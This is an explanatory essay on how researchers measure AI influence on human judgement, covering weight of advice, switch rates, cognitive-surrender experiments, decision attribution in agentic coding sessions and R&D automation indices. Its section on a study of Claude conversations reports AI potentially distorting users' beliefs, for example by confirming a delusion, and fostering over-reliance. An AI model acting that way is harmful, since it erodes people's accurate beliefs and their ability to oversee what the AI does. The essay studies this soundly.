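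Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held a defendant responsible if exposure to something more than doubled the risk of harm. An increase that large guarantees a probability of necessity above 50%, as long as nothing else explains the difference. The agent raised the proportion only from 45% to 60%, so it would fail this test. The probability that the agent changed this manager's recommendation could still be above 50%, since its upper bound is 92%.

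Knowing more about the manager can narrow the bounds a great deal. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) shows how to do this with characteristics measured in the study. Suppose half the managers are cautious and half are bold. With the agent, 90% of the cautious managers and 30% of the bold ones argue for a trial. Without it, 80% and 10% do. The overall averages are still 60% and 45%, but the bounds are now 11–22% for a cautious manager and 67–100% for a bold one. If we don't know which kind she is, the range is 25–42%. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that even incomplete knowledge of how the variables affect each other can tighten the bounds.

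The researchers would have to measure caution before the managers see any suggestions. Jakesch and colleagues asked people only at the end what their opinion had originally been, because stating it first might have made them stick to it. But the assistants had slightly shifted these answers too.

Outside an experiment, people choose whether to use an assistant, so comparing users with non-users can badly overstate its effect. Suppose half of a company's managers choose to use the agent, and 70% of them argue for a trial, compared with 30% of the rest. If we treated the two groups as otherwise alike, the probability of necessity under monotonicity would be (70 − 30)/70 = 57%. But suppose an experiment shows that 45% of all the managers would argue for a trial if nobody had the agent. Currently 50% do, so under monotonicity the agent changed the recommendations of 5% of all managers. Managers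 who use the agent and argue for a trial make up 35% of the total, so the probability is 5/35 = 14%. The first estimate is too high because most of the managers who chose the agent already favoured a trial.

### Short essays, old models and current systems

The effect sizes in these experiments probably don't carry over to current systems. Jakesch and colleagues used a version of GPT-3 that suggested a sentence or two at a time, and the cultural and career-plan experiments used GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which are also old now. Current systems can draft a whole report, so far more of the AI's words can enter the text directly. Their arguments are also better, so they may change more minds.

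Other differences could make the effects smaller in practice. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately chose a strong slant and a topic on which few people have entrenched views. A manager who has dealt with suppliers for twenty years and will have to answer for the contract has more reason to resist a suggestion than somebody earning $1.50 for a post about social media. But suggestions can have an effect even without a deliberate slant. Agarwal and colleagues gave GPT-4o no instruction to favour American culture, and the Indian writers still moved towards it.

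Short tasks also can't show how people change over weeks of use. In the cultural experiment, writers accepted 9.2% of suggestions in the first third of a task and 15.9% in the last third, possibly because the suggestions improved as the model saw more of the text. However, two of the people Bhat and colleagues interviewed said they had come to trust the assistant, and one had begun accepting suggestions without reading them to the end. If this trust keeps growing over longer periods, a five-minute experiment would understate the effect. But Jakesch and colleagues surveyed people's opinions soon after they finished writing, and some of the change may fade.

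A company that wants a figure for its own managers would do better to run the experiment with the agent they use. It could withhold the agent's suggestion of a trial from a random half of reports and count how many of those reports still recommend a trial. It would need to repeat the experiment when the developer replaced the model, because the new model's suggestions might be different or more persuasive.

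## How often does a person's judgement simply follow the AI's?

The writing experiments had to compare groups, because nobody knew what each participant would have written without the AI. For a judgement that takes only a minute, such as estimating a price or reading a scan, researchers can ask the same person twice. The participant answers alone, sees the AI's advice and then gives a final answer. Psychologists call this the judge-advisor system, because one party decides and the other only advises. They first used it to study advice from other people and later extended it to AI, as *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* explains.

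### Weight of advice

When the answers are numbers, the usual measure is

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

Suppose the manager estimates that a year of packaging from Birch will cost $100,000. The agent estimates $160,000, and she settles on $145,000. In thousands, the weight is (145 − 100)/(160 − 100) = 0.75, so she moved three quarters of the way to the agent's figure. The weight is 0 if she ignores the advice, 1 if she adopts it, negative if she moves away from it, and above 1 if she overshoots it.

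People mostly stay closer to their own answer than to the advice they receive. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 independent samples and found an average weight of 0.39, meaning that people moved 39% of the way from their own answer to the advice. They may move further towards AI advice in some settings. General practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI moved 54% of the way to its estimate, according to research that Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) cite in *Stuck on Suggestions*.

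Giving the AI's estimate a high weight can be sensible. If two estimates are independent and equally good, the best combination is halfway between them, and if one is better, it deserves more weight. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) gives a formula for inferring how precise a person thinks the AI is from the weight she gives it. If she weights the two estimates by their precision (the inverse of their variance) and gives the AI's a weight of w, she must think it is w/(1 − w) times as precise as her own. The manager must therefore think the AI's estimate is 0.75/0.25 = 3 times as precise as hers. If she is right, 0.75 is the correct weight.

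The formula fails when the first answer equals the advice, because the denominator is then 0, and it can give extreme values when the two are close. If the advice is $160,000 and the manager lowers her first estimate from $159,000 to $150,000 because she remembers a discount, the weight is −9. Researchers often trim such values. For example, *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* counts every weight above 1 as 1. Rosbach and colleagues warn that trimming can hide how strongly people react.

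They also discuss an alternative measure, the distance a person moved divided by the sum of that distance and the distance still left to the advice. The result always lies between 0 and 1, but it ignores direction. If the first answer is 100 and the advice is 160, final answers of 120 and 40 both give 1/3, although one person moved towards the advice and the other away from it.

None of this is possible without a first answer, because a final answer that matches the AI's could mean that the person adopted it or that she already agreed. But asking for a first answer may change what the researchers are trying to measure. A person who knows that advice is coming may put little thought into her first answer, which would inflate the measured weight of the AI's advice. She may also stick to her first answer because she has written it down, which would reduce that weight.

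Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. The drawback of the break is that people's estimates vary from day to day. An expert might say 40% now and 50% in two weeks without any help. If the AI's estimate happened to be 60%, she would seem to have given it a weight of 0.5. A group that answered twice without AI would show how much of the change is ordinary variation.

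### Switching at the right time

When a judgement is a choice between categories, such as approving or rejecting a loan, the measure is the switch rate, the proportion of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) call this the reliance level in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*.

Suppose a loan officer and an AI system each judge 100 applications. They disagree on 30, and she switches to the AI's answer in 18 of those cases, a switch rate of 60%. Her final decisions match the AI's in 88 cases, but she had reached the same answer herself in 70 of them.

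The switch rate alone doesn't show whether she switched when she should have. Researchers usually define appropriate reliance as following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Suppose the 30 disagreements turned out like this:

| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Officer switched | 12 | 6 |
| Officer kept her answer | 8 | 4 |

She followed 60% of the right recommendations and 60% of the wrong ones, so she wasn't telling them apart. She made 16 correct decisions, compared with 10 if she had ignored the AI and 20 if she had always followed it.

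Guo and colleagues separate how often a person defers to the AI from how well she chooses when to defer. They compare her with two ideal decision-makers. Both make perfect use of the available information, but the second must switch to the AI's answer exactly as often as she did. If the loan files contain enough information to show who is right, the first gets all 30 cases right. The second has only 18 switches, uses them all on cases where the AI is right, and gets 28 right. The officer therefore lost 2 correct decisions by switching too rarely (reliance loss) and 12 by switching in the wrong cases (discrimination loss).

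If nothing in the files showed who was right, the best policy would be to always follow the AI, which is right in two thirds of the disagreements. This would give 20 correct decisions. With only 18 switches, even an ideal decision-maker could expect just 16, which is what the officer achieved. Her entire loss of 4 would then come from switching too rarely, even though she followed six wrong recommendations. The same record can therefore reflect poor discrimination or excessive caution, depending on what she could have known.

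Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with AI help. The researchers who ran it had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People switched to the AI's answer slightly too often, but this did little harm to their performance. Most of the loss in performance came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept. The main calculation exaggerates this loss because it assumes an ideal decision-maker who knows more than anyone could have known, but Guo and colleagues report that a more conservative version supported the same conclusions.

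Giving people more information about the AI can raise the switch rate without helping them tell right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. When these two assessments agreed, people followed the overall advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. They treated agreement as a sign of accuracy, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that it did not indicate accuracy.

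### Experiments with wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, randomly varied whether an AI was right. They gave 1,372 people puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others.

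Shaw and Nave looked for what they call cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. The table shows how often people followed the chatbot when they chose to consult it.

| Experiment | Condition | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| 2 | No time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| 2 | 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% |
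| 3 | No payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| 3 | Payment for accuracy, with feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

The time limit made people less accurate but hardly changed how often they followed wrong answers. Payment and feedback together made people follow wrong answers 22 percentage points less often and right answers slightly more often, so people became better at telling the two apart instead of just trusting the chatbot less.

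The 80% figure overstates how much the chatbot changed people's answers, because many of them would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. In the first experiment, people without AI solved only 45.8% of the puzzles. When the chatbot was wrong, people with access to it solved 31.5%, which is 14.3 points lower, and they consulted it on 52.8% of these puzzles. If the chatbot affected answers only when people consulted it, it led to 14.3/0.528 = 27 fewer correct answers per 100 consultations, whereas people followed it in about 80 of those 100.

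If a study doesn't record people's answers before they see the AI's, it needs a control group. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) included one in an experiment on tutoring decisions. People who saw wrong AI suggestions made the corresponding errors significantly more often than people who saw none. Experienced tutors were less susceptible than participants recruited online.

In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, wrong AI advice led experts to abandon a correct first estimate in about 7% of cases. This count is stricter than Shaw and Nave's because it leaves out anyone who was wrong to begin with. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger, but it didn't make these reversals more frequent.

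Shaw and Nave always combined payment with feedback, so their experiment can't show which of the two helped. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied feedback separately in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants discussed four reasoning questions with an AI assistant that argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. They then discussed a fifth question, on which the assistant argued for either a true or a false answer.

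When participants had learned the correct answer after each conversation, assistants that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and assistants that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, assistants that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and those that had always been right did so no more often. People apparently couldn't tell from the conversations alone which kind of assistant they had. Trust started high and fell when people saw errors, rather than building up as the assistant gave correct answers.

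Payment alone has a smaller effect. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about obscure film details, such as the colour of an animated turtle, and deliberately used an AI model that nearly always got these questions wrong. In one of their five experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Among people who could consult the AI, payment raised the share of correct answers from 10% to 17%. People without AI got 28% right even when they weren't paid.

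Access to the AI also made people less likely to admit ignorance. In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could consult it. In the experiment that measured confidence, the average rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. Weight of advice can't capture the AI's influence on whether a person answers at all, because it measures how far she moves from her first answer, and a person who would have declined has no first answer.

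These percentages probably don't apply to ordinary work with current systems, which make far fewer mistakes. That gives people fewer chances to be misled but also less reason to check, so they might follow a larger share of the wrong answers.

### Signs of surrendered judgement in real conversations

Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely have a record of what a person thought before seeing the AI's answer, and they rarely control whether the AI is right. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of lost judgement in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

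The study defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Conversations seldom show any of this directly, so the study measures disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation has features that could lead to one of these outcomes. The approximate rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

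| What the AI could distort | Example of a severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | A user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | A user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

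Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

Claude Opus 4.5 rated the conversations after a smaller Claude model had screened out irrelevant ones. In a test against human raters, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human rating. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the scale has only four levels and a "moderate" rating counts as close to "severe".

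Small error rates matter when the event being measured is rare. If the model wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe for beliefs, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two thirds of the 0.076% that the study found. The screening erred in the other direction, removing roughly a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

The researchers also looked for evidence of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting sending a message Claude had drafted ("it wasn't me"). They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but none of distorted value judgements. They consider these figures lower bounds, because people who regret a message may never return to tell the chatbot. But a model judged these cases too, and people may regret messages they would have sent without help. The study therefore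 gives a rough rate of worrying conversations and doesn't establish how many people lost their judgement.

The rates in Sharma and colleagues' paper also don't measure how often people follow an AI. They state that deference is not in itself disempowerment. A user who has Claude write a complaint that says exactly what she means has written none of the words, but her action fits her values. Another user might come to believe in a conspiracy during a conversation, and she would be disempowered even if she then made every later decision without asking for advice.

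### When following is a decision

According to Anthropic's summary, most of these users asked questions such as "what should I do?" and accepted the answers, "voluntarily ceding" their judgement rather than being passively manipulated. Whether this was a considered choice depends on why they accepted the answers.

Suppose two managers accept every cost estimate the agent gives them. One compared 200 of the agent's past estimates with the actual bills, found that its errors were half the size of her own, and decided to stop adjusting its figures. The other has never checked the agent's record. Both have a weight of advice of 1 and submit identical estimates, so no measure based on their first or final answers can tell them apart.

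Shaw and Nave accept that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", because deferring to a more accurate system may be the best policy. But people followed the chatbot in 73.2% of the cases where they consulted it and it was wrong, and Shaw and Nave count all of these as surrender. That includes people who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing, and people who followed it because chatbots had usually been right. Someone who solves 46% of such puzzles alone and expects the chatbot to solve 90% has good reason to follow it, and couldn't have known about its hidden instructions.

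How much the careful manager determined depends on which outcome we want to explain. The agent's calculation explains why the estimate is $160,000 and not $150,000, while her decision explains why the company uses the agent's estimates without adjusting them. She therefore has almost no influence on any single figure but a great deal of influence on the policy that produces them all. Similarly, the manager in the first example chose the weights, so her share of the decision is not simply the 0.25 that remains after the weight of 0.75.

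To find out whether somebody weighed the AI's reliability, we need evidence about how they reached their answer. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a laboratory study in which researchers planted misinformation in a chatbot's answers and logged what participants did. The participants had a search engine open beside the chatbot. We can see from such a log who checked a claim, but the careful manager did her checking last month, so she would look just like her colleague in a log of today's work.

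Interviews can cover earlier behaviour. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of software engineering students, two participants had stopped evaluating the information and code that AI gave them. When they got stuck, they turned to AI even more. One of them had a different model explain an error that they couldn't work out alone. This sounds more like a habit that developed over time than a deliberate choice, though people can be mistaken about their own reasons.

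A more direct test is to change the AI's record and see whether the person responds. We could show both managers a month of bills that the agent had badly underestimated. If only the careful manager starts adjusting its figures again, her deference depended on the evidence, unlike her colleague's. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants who received feedback passed a test of this kind on average, since they followed the unreliable assistants much less. Participants without feedback couldn't be tested this way because they had no record to judge by.

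## Who makes the decisions when an AI agent does most of the work?

A manager who accepts an agent's cost estimate has at least seen it, but an agent that works for twenty minutes between messages makes many choices that nobody looks at, such as which files to open and which error messages to ignore. Weight of advice and switch rates can't describe these choices, because the person never gives an answer of her own. Researchers have instead tried to list the decisions in a session and count how many the person and the agent each made.

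Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) does this for about 400,000 sessions that 235,000 people held with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. In each turn of a session, the user writes a prompt and Claude responds with a series of actions, such as reading files, editing code and running commands. A typical session has about four turns. In each turn, Claude takes about ten actions on average and writes about 2,400 words.

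To find out who decided what, a language model reads the transcript and does the following:

1. It lists all the meaningful decisions in the session.
2. It sorts them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run).
3. It assigns each decision to either the user or Claude.

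In Anthropic's count, users made on average about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Kim and colleagues found a similar division in chatbot conversations, though the models did nearly all of the execution. Users probably have a larger share of execution in Anthropic's count because it includes decisions about how to do the work, not just the work itself. For example, a user who tells Claude to write a program in Python has made an execution decision, even if Claude writes all the code.

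The averages cover only interactive sessions. People also run Claude Code without taking part, for example from a script that starts it every night, and Anthropic says this accounts for a substantial share of activity. Across all Claude Code work, users therefore probably make a smaller share of the decisions than the averages indicate.

### Checking the classifier

Anthropic's classifiers also label the kind of work each session involves, and Anthropic could check those labels against telemetry, the data that software records automatically. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code contained code changes. Telemetry doesn't record who made a decision, so the decision counts are harder to check.

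The number of actions Claude took per turn is some indirect evidence that the classifier works. Claude took about eight in sessions where the user made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 where Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. But the classifier uses the same transcript, so a long chain of actions might itself cause it to attribute more decisions to Claude.

Anthropic also reports that its classifiers agree with a strong reference model on most sessions. This is modest evidence that the classifiers are accurate, because two models can make the same mistake. For example, both might count a plan as the user's whenever she approved it. Anthropic acknowledges that the sessions may be "too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth", in which case nobody can calculate how often the classifiers are wrong.

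Even random classifier errors would pull both figures towards 50%, so the real difference between planning and execution could be larger than the reported one. Suppose the classifier assigns 10% of each party's decisions to the other. If users made 75% of the planning decisions, their measured share would be 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 25% = 70%. If they made 12.5% of the execution decisions, their measured share would be 0.9 × 12.5% + 0.1 × 87.5% = 20%.

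The person who took part in a session is often the best person to label it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used this approach for a simpler question in *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026). A model read transcripts and estimated how long each task would have taken without AI. METR compared its answers with 34 human estimates, 26 of them from staff judging their own sessions. The model's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of the human ones, and the correlation was 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. The sample is small, but researchers could check decision counts in the same way by asking users, soon after a session, where each of ten decisions came from. The answers wouldn't be conclusive, because Kim and colleagues found that people's ratings of their own contributions can be unstable.

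### How the counting rule sets the share

Suppose a session contains 10 planning decisions, 7 of them by the user, and 40 execution decisions, 8 of them by the user. These match Anthropic's averages of 70% and 20%, but they don't give a single share until somebody chooses a rule:

| Rule | User's share |
|---|---|
| Count only execution decisions | 8/40 = 20% |
| Count every decision equally | 15/50 = 30% |
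| Give planning and execution equal weight | (70% + 20%)/2 = 45% |
| Count only planning decisions | 7/10 = 70% |

If planning has weight w and execution has weight 1 − w, the user's share is 0.7w + 0.2(1 − w), which exceeds 50% only if w is more than 0.6. The value of w can't be determined from the transcript, because it depends on how much somebody cares about what the program does compared with how it does it.

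The share also depends on how finely the model divides the work. It might list "write the tests" as one decision or each test as a separate decision. If it merged the 40 execution decisions into 10, 2 of them made by the user, her share of all decisions would rise from 30% to 9/20, or 45%. If it split them into 80, 16 of them made by the user, her share would fall to 23/90, or about 26%.

Anthropic calculates the user's share of decisions in each session and then averages those shares, so a quick fix counts as much as a day's work. Suppose a user makes both planning decisions in one session and 8 of the 20 in another. Her shares are 100% and 40%, which average 70%, but she made only 10 of the 22 decisions, or 45%. If Claude does a larger share of the planning in long sessions, users make less than 70% of all planning decisions.

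A good instruction can lower the user's share of the decisions. Each prompt from users whom Claude rated as novices at the task typically led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for experts. An expert accountant might specify exactly which rules a program must enforce, and Claude might then make thirty small choices without consulting her. A novice who has to correct Claude at every step could make a larger share of the decisions but have less control over the result.

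### Plans that the AI proposes and the user accepts

Suppose the manager asks the agent for a tool to track Birch's deliveries. The agent proposes a spreadsheet that updates every night, and she replies, "Yes, go ahead." The classifier must assign this planning decision to one party, but the agent had the idea and the manager authorised it.

The rule for such cases can change the result a great deal. Suppose 3 of the user's 7 planning decisions in the example were proposals by Claude that she accepted. If they belong to whoever proposed them, her share of the planning falls from 70% to 40%, and her share of all decisions falls from 30% to 24%. It would be more informative to report the categories separately:

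| How the planning decision came about | Number |
|---|---|
| The user proposed it | 4 |
| Claude proposed it and the user approved it | 3 |
| Claude went ahead without asking | 3 |

The middle row still covers very different cases. The manager may have compared the spreadsheet with two alternatives and chosen it because her colleagues already use spreadsheets, or she may approve whatever the agent proposes. If she sees only one plan, the agent's choice of which plan to show her can matter as much as her power to refuse it.

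A company could test whether the manager's approval depends on the plan. In a safe copy of its systems, it could occasionally have the agent propose a plan with a serious flaw, such as a tool that would share one supplier's prices with another. If she rejects nine out of ten flawed plans and accepts nearly all the sound ones, her approval affects which plans go ahead. If she accepts every plan, the company would get the same plans with automatic approval. She might behave differently if she knew about a particular test, so the company would have to tell her in advance that tests happen, but not when.

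The count may leave out some decisions. For example, the agent might keep the tool's default settings, which make the spreadsheet visible to everyone in the company, without either party discussing it. A model that lists decisions from the transcript could easily miss this one, although it may be the one that causes trouble.

### Who sets the direction in everyday conversations?

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies of how people use Claude. One of them, Stanford's Social and Language Technologies (SALT) Lab, examined which roles people keep when they work with AI. According to Anthropic's summary, people set the direction while Claude assisted in nearly three quarters of conversations, and they usually adapted Claude's output. In over half of the conversations, people delegated work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that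 people mostly keep such work for themselves.

The study used about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. As Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains, Claude read each conversation and answered a fixed set of questions the researchers had written. A program then counted the answers to multiple-choice questions and grouped similar answers to open-ended ones. To protect users' privacy, the researchers saw only the totals and descriptions of the groups.

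They therefore couldn't open a conversation to check whether Claude had judged it correctly. They first tried their questions on WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations, where they could read the originals. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use, and some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories with Claude conversations. Anthropic removed one question from the results of another group, at the University of Oxford, because it strongly suspected that the wording had caused this problem.

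The appendix also warns that Claude will answer a question even when the conversation contains almost no evidence. If asked how a user feels about running, Claude might conclude that she dislikes it because she asked for book recommendations. Asking Claude who set a conversation's direction could have the same weakness. Someone who asks "What should I do about my landlord?" has started the conversation but left Claude to suggest a course of action, so it isn't obvious who set the direction.

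The finding that people usually adapt Claude's output has a different limitation. A transcript shows when a user asks for changes, but not what she does after copying the text into an email. She might rewrite it completely or send it unchanged. The finding is therefore better evidence of what people do during a conversation than of how much of Claude's output they end up using.

The three quarters is a proportion of conversations, while the 70% in the coding sessions is an average share of decisions, so one doesn't confirm the other. A person could set the general direction in every conversation and still make only a minority of the planning decisions. The SALT Lab's sample also covered only individual free and paid accounts, not Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, so the proportion may be different when employees use their company's account. People who directed the work also varied in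 how well they understood what Claude produced, which affects how much their approval of it can mean.

### Three figures for one company

Anthropic also publishes figures about its own staff's work with Claude, and these give very different impressions of how much the AI does:

| Measure | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code merged into the company's codebase that Claude wrote | Over 80% | May 2026 |
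| Research and development work that Claude led | 26% | August 2026 |
| Research and development work that Claude did fully autonomously | None of the parts measured | August 2026 |

The code figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and the other two come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 page. All three can be true of the same work. For example, if an engineer tells Claude exactly how to reorganise a program and checks each change, Claude writes 100% of the lines but neither leads the work nor does it autonomously.

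Humans did not write all of the other 20% of the code. *When AI builds itself* explains in a footnote that the company's system for attributing code has gaps, and that the remaining lines include code that other programs generated automatically. For example, suppose that out of 100 lines, the system attributes 82 to Claude and misses 3 more that Claude wrote, and another program generated 6. Humans then wrote 9 lines, half of the 18 not attributed to Claude. Claude's share also depends on which code is counted. The company's leaders have publicly estimated it at 90% or more, but they included scripts and experimental code that never reach production.

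A person's share of the lines can also fall even if she writes as many as before. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. An engineer who wrote 100 lines a day in 2024 and still does would have written only 12.5% of the 800 lines she now merges. In practice, many engineers have moved from writing code to directing and reviewing it, and one employee reported writing no code for about five months.

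More lines of code don't mean proportionally more progress. In 2025, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, its engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value. Models have improved a lot since then, so the guess may now be too low, but the reasoning still applies. Anthropic itself says that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

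### How the R&D Automation Index works

The 26% comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale proposed by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) takes its name from O\*NET, a US database that describes the tasks in about 1,000 occupations. Economists use O\*NET to study automation, but its descriptions are too broad for AI research. One task for computer scientists is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could cover nearly everything they do. Epoch AI instead divided AI research into more than sixty tasks, such as watching a training run for problems, and rated how far current AI automates each one:

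| Level | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, for example by looking something up |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task while a human drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Does large parts under close direction, while a human makes the decisions and puts the parts together |
| 4 | Leads, completing most of the task from a high-level request, while a human supervises, corrects and approves |
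| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

For its index, Anthropic has Claude rate a sample of the company's research and development tasks on this scale. Claude led 26% of the work, which on this scale means a person still supervised it and could correct or reject it.

The share of work that Claude led rose enormously over six months, from less than 1% in February, but a share above a threshold can rise quickly even when the underlying change is modest. Suppose a company samples 100 tasks and rates 99 of them at level 3 and one at level 4. Six months later, 74 are at level 3 and 26 at level 4. The share of work that AI leads has grown 26-fold, while the average rating has gone from 3.01 to 3.26. However, averaging the ratings treats every step on the scale as the same size, and going from directing the AI closely to giving it a high-level request may change a person's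 job far more than going from level 1 to level 2.

Choosing between levels 3 and 4 also takes judgement. "Make this training code faster without changing its results" already specifies the goal and the test of success, even though it sounds like a high-level request. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective" and invites others to develop better ones, for example with tests that a company runs internally.

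Weighting matters here, as it did with the coding sessions. Suppose AI leads 26 of 100 tasks. If those tasks would each take a person one hour and the other 74 would each take four, AI leads only 26/322 = 8% of the work by time. If the AI-led tasks would instead take four hours each and the others one, AI leads 104/178 = 58%.

Claude can rate far more tasks than staff could, but it is rating its own role. If it tends to overlook guidance that people gave each other in meetings, which doesn't appear in the records it reads, it will rate its role too highly. A panel of engineers could rate a random sample of the same tasks to see how large such errors are. Their ratings could also be biased, since engineers may prefer to think they were in charge.

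### Evidence and criticism from outside

From August to October 2026, METR used internal data and staff interviews to examine how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to a summary by Globaia, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. METR also found that AI was mainly helping researchers and couldn't yet make major advances on its own in the most important parts of model training. Anthropic likewise found that no part of the work it measured was fully autonomous.

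If the 80% means that without AI the pace would have been 1.2 times the earlier one instead of 2 times, then AI accounts for 0.8 of the 2 units of progress. AI's share of the research is then 40%, not the 80% a reader might assume. Even the 40% describes only how fast the work goes, not who decides what the work should be.

Readers also can't check most of METR's reasoning, so they have to trust its judgement on the points that matter most. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. An outside assessment is still better than a company's own.

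Epoch AI has tested autonomy more directly by leaving the human out. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes agents trying to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. In the paper's technique, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. At best, the agents achieved 15% of its performance gains, although they used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. The test used only one technique, so agents might do much better or worse on others. The finding is also compatible with the 26%, because an agent can lead many separate tasks without being able to carry a whole project from idea to result.

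A broader objection is that outsiders learn only what companies choose to release. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases". A company can choose which measure to publish, and publishing 80% gives a different impression from publishing 26%. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several independent organisations access to its internal data to monitor measures such as the index, which would answer part of this objection.

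Another option is to follow several measures at once, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes. One of them is the capital share of research spending, the part that goes to things like computing power instead of staff. Unlike Claude's ratings, this comes from a company's accounts. But it would be a poor measure of who decides, because a company could double its spending on chips while the same ten people went on choosing every experiment. The paper also proposes tracking how automation affects people's ability to oversee the research, which is closer to control than to spending or code.

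### Would the AI have chosen a better next step?

Counts of decisions show who chose, but not whether the other party would have chosen better. Anthropic tested this with sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude Code on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour before the session got back on track. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the proposed step or the researcher's was better.

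Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5, its best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and that Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Each figure is based on 129 moments and has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. To check whether the judge favoured the models, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments at which the researcher had made a strong choice, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

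The 64% therefore doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, and Anthropic says the test isn't a like-for-like comparison. Across both sets of moments, Claude's overall rate depends on how common detours are. If they make up 10% of all moments and the researcher chooses well in the rest, Claude wins 0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20% = 24% of the time. For Claude to win half the time, detours would have to make up more than 68% of moments. Many moments are probably neither clear detours nor clearly good choices, and the test doesn't cover those.

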